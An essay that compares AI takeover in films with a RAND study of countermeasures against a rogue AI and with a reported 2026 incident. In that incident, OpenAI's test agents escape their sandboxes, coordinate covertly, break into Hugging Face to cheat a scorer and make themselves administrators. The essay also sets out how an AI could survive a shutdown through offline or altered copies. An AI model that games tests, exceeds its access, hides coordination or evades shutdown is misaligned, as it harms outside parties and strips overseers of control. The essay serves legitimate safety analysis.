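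The second departure is GAIA, an AI that will control the whole planet with nobody alive to correct it. Sobeck's team has a little over a year to build it. This is as clear a case of a critical try as one could imagine, and it succeeds. GAIA could have let the new humans die, or never made them, but it cares for them as its makers hoped. *Horizon Zero Dawn* therefore treats military robots as an insoluble problem, but assumes a gifted team can align a far more capable AI in a hurry. Yudkowsky would say that aligning the more capable AI is the harder problem.

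Sobeck did plan for some mistakes. One of GAIA's subsystems, HADES, could wipe out a failed biosphere so that GAIA could start again, but this depended on GAIA surviving every failure.

Long after GAIA has succeeded, a mysterious signal wakes HADES, the reset button, and it sets out to destroy life again. GAIA blows itself up to stop HADES, but HADES escapes. As a last resort, GAIA has arranged the birth of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck. When HADES tries to reactivate Faro's robots, Aloy stabs it with a device that overrides its programming. Despite its bleak history, the game ends with the hero shutting down the AI, though HADES isn't quite dead. After the credits, a former ally captures what is left of it for questioning.

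### Saving and reloading

Aloy also gets second tries that aren't part of the story. Players save their progress at campfires and return to an earlier save when a machine kills her. In the story she never died, so she has no memory of the failed attempt, but the player remembers where the machine was standing and which part of it to shoot.

Suppose a player has a 10% chance of winning a hard fight. With twenty attempts, the chance of winning at least once is about 88%, even if the player learns nothing from losing. The story keeps only the attempt that worked. The chance of winning ten such fights in a row, each at the first attempt, would be one in ten billion. In reality, France could not replay its 1940 campaign after losing it.

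A player who reloads a saved game knows about a defeat that hasn't happened for anyone else, as Sarah Connor does through time travel. In 1991 Brians described *Terminator 2* as a video game with a boy at the controls and an enemy that keeps putting itself back together for another round. Early in the film John Connor is in an arcade playing *Missile Command*, in which the player defends cities from missiles. The game has no final victory, because the missiles keep coming until the cities are gone, but the player can then put in another coin and start again.

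### Is AI risk like The Terminator?

People who worry about AI have often been keen to say that the danger isn't like *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that films about robots that hate humanity and attack it with guns had damaged work on the problem. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneous malice in AI a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky was tired of seeing a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

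skluug, who quotes all three in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks they are wrong about the film. Time travel aside, skluug accepts the comparison. People may build an AI more powerful than they are, it may not share their goals, and it may then kill them. Skynet doesn't hate anyone in the first two films. It sees people as a threat, and in the second it acts because they are trying to switch it off, which is close to what safety researchers actually fear.

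skluug has the stronger argument about the motive. Piper's description would fit Cameron's 1982 treatment, where the computer wants to be rid of human folly, but not the dialogue he filmed. skluug admits to having no relevant expertise, but the script is enough to judge this point.

The comparison is weaker for how the conflict unfolds. skluug concedes that the war is more or less a fair fight and that the machines never do anything especially clever, and explains that there would be no film if people had no chance. On that view, the real danger is worse than *The Terminator*. But the fair fight matters because it gives people decades to learn how to beat Skynet, and according to the no-retry argument, they would not have that time in reality.

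Some researchers expect a different kind of disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews based a Vox article on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano, with the headline that AI disaster "won't look like the Terminator". The headline fits one of the scenarios, but in the other AIs seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant power of every kind, including control of the military, and that this scenario was more like *The Terminator*.

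VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* raises another objection, that an AI can be whatever its makers want, so the makers are the bigger worry. The article fairly laments the lack of people like Dyson, who give up their work when they learn where it leads. But it also reports experiments in which some models sabotaged the scripts meant to shut them down, which their makers presumably did not want. The alignment problem exists because makers cannot reliably get the AI they want.

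Gomstyn and Jonker, two writers at IBM, offer the most practical challenge. They argue that fairly ordinary engineering could have prevented most AI disasters in films. Their suggestions include remote kill switches, limits on what an AI can connect to, and other AIs to check its decisions. Ben Gelman of the security firm Sophos tells them that the way to deal with Skynet is to give it no outgoing connections, and then "you shut down these physical systems and the AI turns off".

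That would work on a computer that only gives advice, but Skynet has to be connected to the bombers and missiles it controls. The obvious safeguard would be to have Skynet recommend a launch and let a person decide. In the second film, the government has deliberately removed that person. Gomstyn and Jonker are right that sensible precautions would have prevented the war, but the characters had them and gave them up.

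Their other remedies depend on when people use them. A remote kill switch, much like the plug that Skynet's operators reached for, would have to act before Skynet could launch its missiles. A second AI might block the order to fire if it was reliable and Skynet couldn't deceive it. In the third film, though, Skynet is the program that officials turn on to deal with a dangerous program. Gelman's disconnection would also come too late in that film, because Skynet has already spread to the civilian internet.

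Gomstyn and Jonker also suggest having many developers, so that one company's robots could defend people against another's. This could help against a single rogue system, but not if the AIs worked together, which is what worries Carlsmith. Gomstyn and Jonker admit that methods for aligning AI are not foolproof.

Whether anyone would keep a real Skynet disconnected depends on what they would lose by doing so. Scharre expects rivalry between armies to push them to hand more decisions to machines, but he notes that American policy keeps a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments in *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Terminator 2* all dropped that rule because they thought it would make the country safer.

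## Mission: Impossible, Transcendence and Age of Ultron, where code or force beats a machine with many copies

The hero of *Terminator 3* brings explosives but finds no core to blow up, so he can't stop the nuclear attack. A writer who puts an AI on every network but still wants people to win has to give them a way to reach every copy. In the latest *Mission: Impossible* films and in *Transcendence*, hostile code destroys or traps all the copies at once. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the heroes shut the machine out of the internet and then smash its bodies one by one.

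The problem is realistic. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, as Vox notes in an article on research at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank. An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown could copy itself onto every server it had access to while people were still trying to turn it off. Stopping it might then require shutting down all or much of the internet.

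A villain like that is also hard to film. In Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7*, Jendresen, who co-wrote both recent films, describes the challenge of conveying on screen the fear of something so abstract. McQuarrie had been discussing an AI villain with Tom Cruise since about 2018, but according to SlashFilm he held off because he worried it would feel "too intellectual".

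Hollywood has long made abstract plots concrete by giving everyone an object to chase. The film scholar Gunning (2025), in *Impossible Reality*, recalls that Pearl White, who starred in the 1914 serial *The Perils of Pauline*, called this object "the weenie". Alfred Hitchcock called it a MacGuffin. Gunning thinks the gadgets in *The Final Reckoning* are of no interest in themselves and exist only to set off the stunts. Audiences probably see them that way too, but the plot also needs the gadgets to give the hero a centre to attack. Gunning notes that the film opens with a voice, presumably the AI's, adapting an old description of God and ending with the words "There is no center".

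### The Entity and its lost source code

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) is a program called the Entity. It began as a cyber weapon, and its makers tested it by sending it to sabotage a new Russian submarine, the Sevastopol. It tricked the crew into sinking their own vessel with a torpedo, then escaped onto the world's networks. Buckmaster writes in *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* that it uses any computer system at its disposal, "which is every computer system".

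The Entity can get into intelligence and banking networks. It imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to lead Cruise's character, Ethan Hunt, into a fight, and it predicts that one of its own agents will betray it. The heroes respond by using paper archives and analogue radio. The Conversation's *Mission Impossible* identifies this return to old technology as one of the film's themes. In the sequel, they learn where the submarine sank from an exiled CIA analyst who memorized the coordinates, and whose memory is one of the few records the Entity can't read or alter.

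They need the wreck because it holds the Entity's original source code, the instructions that programmers write and a computer turns into the working program. Governments hope to use the code to control the Entity, while Hunt wants to destroy it. According to Inverse, *The Final Reckoning* (2025) reveals that the code came from the Rabbit's Foot, the mysterious object Hunt stole in *Mission: Impossible III*. That film, which Bordwell analyzed in 2007, had no AI in its story until *The Final Reckoning* added the connection.

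By then the Entity controls eight of the world's nine nuclear arsenals and plans to wipe out humanity. A nuclear war would also wreck the networks it runs on, so it plans to wait in a vault deep under South Africa that holds a huge archive of the world's data. Luther Stickell, the team's hacker, has written a hostile program, the "poison pill", in a laboratory with no connection to the outside world. When Hunt plugs the pill into the module that holds the Entity's source code, the Entity should mistake a small storage drive for the vault's computer and move into it.

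Grace, a pickpocket, then has 100 milliseconds to trap it there, according to GamesRadar's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained*. A person usually takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so she would have to start moving before she saw the signal. Hunt, meanwhile, is falling under a burning parachute. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained* puts the odds at "one in a trillion", but the plan works, just before the missiles launch.

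The vault is the best idea in the film. An AI that starts a nuclear war needs somewhere to survive it, a problem the *Terminator* films never dealt with, and that need gives people a good guess about where and when to find it. But the Entity moves into the vault without leaving a copy behind, even though a program can copy itself to a new place and stay in the old one too. It could have tried the drive with one copy and waited to see what happened.

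The Entity also seems oddly careless. It can predict its own agent's betrayal, yet it doesn't expect an ambush at the vault, even though it told Hunt earlier in the film that it needs the vault. Luther's isolated laboratory explains why it might not know how the poison pill works, but not why it expects no trap at all.

The President's advisers believe that destroying the Entity would also destroy cyberspace. Hunt's team traps it instead, and the world loses electricity only for a moment. Gizmodo's *Ethan Hunt Doesn’t Die in the New ‘Mission Impossible’* reports that fellow director Guillermo del Toro wanted the Entity to scream in defeat. McQuarrie let it survive because he thought destroying it was "a hollow and empty idea" when somebody else could make another. The *Terminator* sequels make the same point with Legion, the AI that takes Skynet's place.

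In the last scene, Grace hands Hunt the drive in a London crowd. If it works as Luther intended, Hunt now has the only copy of the most dangerous program in the world, and nobody else seems to have a say in what he does with it.

### A cure that ends civilization

In *Transcendence* (2014), people suffer the full consequences of a remedy of this kind. Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an anti-technology group shot him with a radioactive bullet. His wife, Evelyn, uploads his mind to a computer. When the group comes to destroy the equipment, she connects him to the internet by satellite, so he no longer needs the machines when the attackers wreck them a few minutes later.

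Over the next two years, Will builds a laboratory under a desert town. He heals the sick with microscopic machines, and Evelyn becomes frightened when she learns that he can also control the people he has healed. His old friend Max Waters and the group that shot him write a virus to delete his source code. Because Will has by then spread to every networked computer in the world, the virus will also bring down technological civilization.

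Evelyn agrees to deliver the virus. She will infect herself and ask Will to upload her mind, as she once uploaded his. The plan fails because Will immediately realises she is infected. Soldiers then shell the laboratory, destroying much of its power supply and fatally wounding Evelyn. The group's leader threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will has only enough power left to save Evelyn or upload the virus. Evelyn asks him to save Max, and he uploads it.

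The virus works as its makers hoped, but only after Will recognizes it and decides to let it in. It wouldn't have worked on the Entity or Skynet, because neither would die to save a friend. People survive because Will still cares about two of them, so it is hard to see why they needed to kill him. His final words suggest that he wanted to repair the Earth for Evelyn's sake. His enemies couldn't be sure of that, and it was reasonable to fear a machine that could take over people's bodies. They may well have ended modern civilization to get rid of an AI that meant them no harm.

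Three years later, in a world without electricity, Max visits the Casters' old garden, which is inside a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks electromagnetic signals. He sees a drop of water from a sunflower clean a puddle of oil, because some of Will's microscopic machines have survived inside the cage. The film presents this as a consolation at the end of a love story. If the AI were hostile, the same scene would mean that people had given up electricity, medicine and telephones to gain three years, and would have to fight it again without computers.

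### Ultron, one body at a time

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark and the scientist Bruce Banner use an AI they found inside an alien gem to finish a global defence program called Ultron. Ultron concludes that it must exterminate humanity to save the Earth. It attacks its makers, escapes and builds itself an army of robot bodies.

Force alone can't beat Ultron while it can leave a broken body through the internet and move to another. Stark and Banner respond by loading J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's AI assistant, into a synthetic body that Ultron had been making for itself. J.A.R.V.I.S. had survived an attack by Ultron by hiding on the internet. The new being, Vision, cuts Ultron off from the network during the final battle. After that, Ultron exists only in a limited number of robots.

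Before that happens, the Avengers come to blows over whether to wake Vision. The two men who made Ultron by accident are asking everyone to trust their next AI. The argument ends when Vision lifts Thor's hammer, which only a worthy person can pick up. Safety researchers would love to have a test like this, because it checks an AI's character directly and an AI that knew about it still couldn't cheat.

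The rest is combat, where destroying almost all of Ultron's bodies isn't enough. Suppose Ultron has a thousand bodies and the heroes have a 99% chance of destroying each one. They should expect about ten to escape, and their chance of destroying all thousand is about 0.004%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each body to about one in ten thousand.

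The film comes close to making this point. Ultron has built a machine to lift a city into the sky and drop it, which would cause a global extinction, and Wanda Maximoff is guarding the controls. She leaves her post to avenge her brother by destroying Ultron's main body. While she is away, a single ordinary drone reaches the controls and the city starts to fall. Stark and Thor shatter the city in the air, and Vision tracks down the last robot afterwards.

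Ultron makes itself much easier to defeat by bringing its army to one city and fighting there in person. It could have sent a dozen robots to other continents, or stored itself on a computer with no network connection. A copy would then have survived while the Avengers believed they had won.

In an episode of Marvel's animated series *What If...?* (2021), Ultron wins the fight. It gets the body that should have become Vision's and kills almost everybody. Two surviving heroes infect one of its drones with a hostile program, but Ultron has left for another universe and the program can't reach it. In the next episode, a team of heroes from several universes tries again, and the program works.

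### What has to be true for each plan to work

| Requirement | *The Final Reckoning* | *Transcendence* | *Age of Ultron* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies share one flaw | Yes. The poison pill, once joined to the original source code, affects the whole Entity | Yes. One virus deletes Will everywhere it can reach | Only in part. Vision removes Ultron from the network, but every robot needs its own fight |
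| No isolated backup exists | Assumed. Hunt's drive then becomes one | No. The garden preserves some of Will's machines | Assumed |
| The AI fails to foresee the plan | Yes, although it predicts other human choices | No. Will spots the virus and accepts it | Yes. Ultron doesn't prepare for losing the internet |
| People act at exactly the right time | Within 100 milliseconds | Not very. The attack has to weaken Will before he can heal Evelyn | Within minutes, before the city lands |

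None of these requirements is absurd on its own, but the heroes need nearly all of them to be met together, and they usually can't check any of them beforehand. A plan that rests on four untested assumptions would normally be too risky to try, though people facing imminent disaster might try it anyway.

### Old copies, altered copies and a disk in a drawer

A hostile program exploits a particular weakness in its target, such as a bug or a kind of input the target handles badly, and it needs a path to the target. A copy of the AI survives if it lacks the weakness or the program can't reach it.

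An attack that exploits a mistake in a program may fail on copies made before the mistake, or on altered copies that have lost it, perhaps by accident. *The Final Reckoning* gets this backwards when Hunt attaches the poison pill to the Entity's oldest version and it works on the newest. The more a program has changed since its first version, the less likely an attack on that version is to affect it, and the Entity has had plenty of time to change.

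Offline storage is simpler still, because nothing harmful can reach a disconnected disk over a network. In June 2017, malware named NotPetya wiped the shipping company Maersk's network, including about 150 servers that all held the same essential records. One server in Ghana escaped because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the rest. An AI could recover in the same way from a copy it had deliberately stored offline.

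Survivors also make the same attack less useful next time, much as bacteria that survive an antibiotic can give rise to a resistant population. If 990 of a thousand copies have the weakness, the hostile program removes 99% of them, but the ten that remain are all immune. If those ten double in number every day, there will be 1,280 after a week, and using the same program again will do nothing.

People may not notice that this has happened, because an empty network looks the same whether the last copy is gone or stored on a disk, as with Arbital's hidden backup.

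### The best case for the films

Real computers can also share a flaw, because millions of them run the same software. Engineers call this a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can destroy. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world with a faulty update, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries.

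Each copy of an AI model contains the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, so an input that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others. If the copies in Ultron's thousand bodies all share a flaw, and a hostile program has a 50% chance of exploiting it, people have a 50% chance of removing every copy they can reach, compared with almost no chance if they fight the copies separately.

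An AI might also have a good reason to leave its copies unaltered. If it can't be certain how a change would affect a copy's goals, altering its copies could create rivals. It would face its own version of the alignment problem, and might prefer identical copies that share a weakness to altered copies whose goals might differ from its own.

Hardware gives people another advantage. A copy of an AI on a disk can't plan, persuade or attack anyone until a computer runs it, and the largest models need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. People might not have to find every disk if they could control the few places able to run the copies. For this reason some security researchers want governments to track advanced chips, much as they already track the material for nuclear weapons.

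These arguments make a human victory over a badly prepared AI quite believable, but they weaken as the AI gets more capable. A careful one could test its copies for shared flaws, keep several different versions and learn to run on less hardware. The films' plots depend on a machine that can outthink every government on Earth but has never made a backup that differs from its other copies.

### RAND's three ways to fight a rogue AI

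*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options a government could use against such an AI and what each would require. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens a catastrophe, and can keep going without human maintenance. He told Vox that when people discuss such scenarios, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the paper covers three of those options.

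The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which can burn out electronics and damage power grids. The strongest part of the pulse covers a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how well this would work, and the only practical way to find out is to set one off. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse to about a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection.

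The pulse could knock out power, telephones and computers across whole countries, and people would need all three to deal with whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had backups or protected robots, the attack might hurt humanity more than the machine. The pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better if people know which computers matter.

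Even shutting down the internet, which sounds gentler, would interrupt banking, emergency services, industry and the armed forces, and people would suffer more the longer it lasted. It would also be very hard, because the internet has no master switch and engineers designed it to route around failures. The United States might try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic, but many of the companies whose help it would need are abroad. It could more easily interfere with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of the central servers. But a capable AI could use the addresses without the directory, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem".

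Cutting the physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. There are more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned and over a thousand exchange points where networks meet, as well as private links and satellites. Cutting the busiest connections would slow the AI's copies and make it harder for them to work together. But even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise the search without the internet.

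Vermeer's last option is to attack the AI with other software. One version, "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs. He would ideally include a kill switch so that people could get their computers back afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it. The other version, a "hunter/killer" AI, would seek out the rogue one and delete it. It would have an advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could steal.

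McQuarrie says AI experts told him that only AI could now combat AI. But an AI built to stop a rogue one may need as much freedom as its target in order to win, and Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to build one that is both strong enough and reliably under human control. The Avengers face the same problem in Age of Ultron when Stark and Banner create Vision to fight Ultron. They decide to trust him after he lifts Thor's magic hammer, a test that real developers don't have.

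Vermeer suggests that a government could combine the three, starting with the hunting software and using nuclear explosions only if everything else failed, but he doubts even this would be enough. He considers AI tools the most promising option, though still highly speculative, and finds that no existing method is likely to be reliable. He recommends that governments plan a joint response before a crisis, do more research on other methods, and above all prevent such an AI from spreading.

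Vermeer looked only at things that the United States could do alone, at short notice, with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The paper therefore doesn't show that people would lose to every AI that escaped. But in the films, a small team saves the whole world with a single action, without asking anyone, and Vermeer gives good reasons to think that this is the hardest way to do it.

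A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, describes another RAND paper, which is optimistic that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. One advantage of this approach is that defenders of a power station don't need to find the AI's copies or know how many there are. They only need to keep the copies out, but they would have to succeed every time against an opponent that could keep trying.

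All of this assumes that people know what they are fighting. Hunt does, because the Entity introduces itself by name. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack. Only in the second round, about a week later in the game, did they learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known reason. Finding out who was responsible was one of the main things they needed to do before they could shape an international response. Officials who suspected a foreign government might have spent that week planning retaliation against the wrong enemy.

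## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, faced much the same situation as the officials in RAND's exercise. It discovered that an intruder had spent a weekend inside its systems. On July 16 the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent and that it didn't know which model the agent ran on.

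Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a test on OpenAI's computers and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

### Cheating on an impossible test

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It left off some of the safeguards its public products have so that it could measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet and no permitted way to communicate with the others.

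According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models before July, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Some agents found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Flaws in the same service then let them onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym, and got in by combining login details exposed online with previously unknown software flaws.

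Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, running programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private collections of code. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.

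Many of the agents already had the answers because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates them. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, also does something dangerous to win a game, but it doesn't know that the stakes are real. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. One agent stopped because it judged that it shouldn't do real harm to outside systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and carried on. The records that came out in August contradict Fortune's (2026) account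 from July, which ran under a heading that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. A few refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left it alone, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

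| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | A team inside OpenAI noticed |
| June 27 | Searched OpenAI's research network for openings | Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the software service until it failed | OpenAI removed the agents' access, repaired the service and resumed testing |
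| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Testing continued |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and announced it |

The repair in early July wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been cooperating. Agents set up a new board the day after testing resumed. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI later found that this training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding computers for ways to cheat, and wiping the server did not remove that behaviour from the model.

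A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had worried that companies would respond to early failures in just this way.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It was using a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the intruders. It then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models, which Fortune identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

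OpenAI discovered the agents' break-in at Hugging Face almost by accident. Its alert on July 19 concerned its own network, but the next day responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

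The length of the incident depends on when one starts counting. Hugging Face says in its timeline that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI stopped the tests eleven days after the agents set up their second message board and almost ten weeks after one of them left the first note.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for days. Wijk and colleagues found that it weakened sharply on July 12, because many of the agents' runs had ended and those that remained had found little of use. Most of the agents ran out of time, and nobody beat them in a final fight. All the main coordinators that the investigators identified had stopped by that morning. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, cancelled the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

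### How people switch off a real system

OpenAI's responders had no single switch that would shut everything down. They began by stopping the ExploitGym runs, which stopped those agents. In the first hours of July 20, they closed six programs the agents had started elsewhere in the network, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also rebuilt the affected machines and cut the sandboxes off from outside networks.

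The accounts and keys mattered because they can outlast the agents that made them. On July 19 a different unreleased model, working on a separate test, came across key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. In films, a machine usually returns because a copy of it has survived, but here another model could use the earlier agents' access even if none of them had survived.

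The responders also had to deal with the file that holds the model's weights, because anyone who has it can start new agents even after every running one is stopped. By July 23 OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 29 it shut down a little-used version that it had missed, so switching off the whole family on the company's own computers took ten days.

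All these steps depend on controlling the computers the model runs on. If somebody copies the weights to a machine elsewhere, that copy will still work after the developer stops its own copies and cancels every password. In one harmless case, Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, using weights published by the model's maker, Z.ai, so Z.ai couldn't have switched that copy off.

A system can also be hard to unplug even if nobody has copied it. It may gain power faster than people can react, or where nobody is looking. It may have so many parts that losing one makes little difference. People may depend on it too much to turn it off, as Kaczynski predicted, or it may be able to defend itself, like Colossus.

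OpenAI's agents worked quickly, went unnoticed for days and numbered in the hundreds. But no customer depended on the research model, so OpenAI could lock it away without disrupting anyone's business. Locking away the model behind a popular product would have been much harder.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to stay switched on either. Wijk and colleagues describe agents recruiting others that had little time left, and persuading them to try risky experiments for the group's benefit. Some recruits crashed or ended their own runs in the process. This is unlike HAL's behavior, but it fits the reasoning about the coffee robot, which has no need to protect itself if another robot will finish the job. In other tests in 2025 and 2026, some models did interfere with attempts to shut them down.

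Somebody also has to decide to use the switch. On June 27 OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run but decided they didn't need to. The company now expects them to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns to be fully automatic in severe cases.

### An export order turns off two models

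The American government had already caused a much larger shutdown. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026) because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

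A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department relied on its power to control exports, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used that power in this way. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them.

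Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, new models would essentially stop coming out. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But its complaint that the letter gave no details of the danger is fair, whoever was right about the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and set out in law.

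A notice reproduced by Willison shows that the department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

This was about as easy as a shutdown can be, because the company controlled access to the models and obeyed the order, the models had no part in the decision, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Even so, an order aimed at foreigners cut off everyone. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the recalled product.

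### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would give the government a more precise tool. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

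Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single suspicious account and shut the model down completely. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, in which the measures match the danger. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power or disable one of its abilities before turning it off. It might also move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This partly addresses Saunders's problem of an AI that nobody dares to switch off, although the bill provides no money for backups.

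In an emergency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a company to take any of these steps that was proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users what was happening and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company could go to court. It could also ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request wouldn't suspend the order.

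The records are meant to help people "actually learn from failures", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Keeping the weights would help investigators, but somebody would have to guard them. Ethan Hunt has the same problem with the drive at the end of *The Final Reckoning*.

### Would it have helped?

The bill's text fits neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Anthropic order well, although according to the same press release it addresses the problems behind both.

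The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. In a covered incident, a model interferes with a shutdown, hides something from its monitors, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. These count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

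A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were plainly not one. The lawyer would have more trouble with the requirement that the company offers the system to others. The Anthropic case is awkward for a different reason, since it involved people getting past a model's safeguards, and the company knew of no resulting harm.

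The timing may explain why the bill fits the break-in poorly. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, so whoever wrote it almost certainly didn't have OpenAI's agents in mind.

An emergency order would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it understood what was happening. The duty to report might have done more if it had covered internal testing. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May, so with a 15-day deadline, officials could have had a report by mid-June, a month before the break-in. The officials would still have had to see why the message board mattered, which OpenAI's own incident leaders did not.

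### Supporters and critics

The bill's supporters include several groups that campaign for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial case: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a great step but wants more work on the risk of human extinction. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi, who blogs regularly about AI safety, found the 15-page bill a lot more straightforward than a rival bill.

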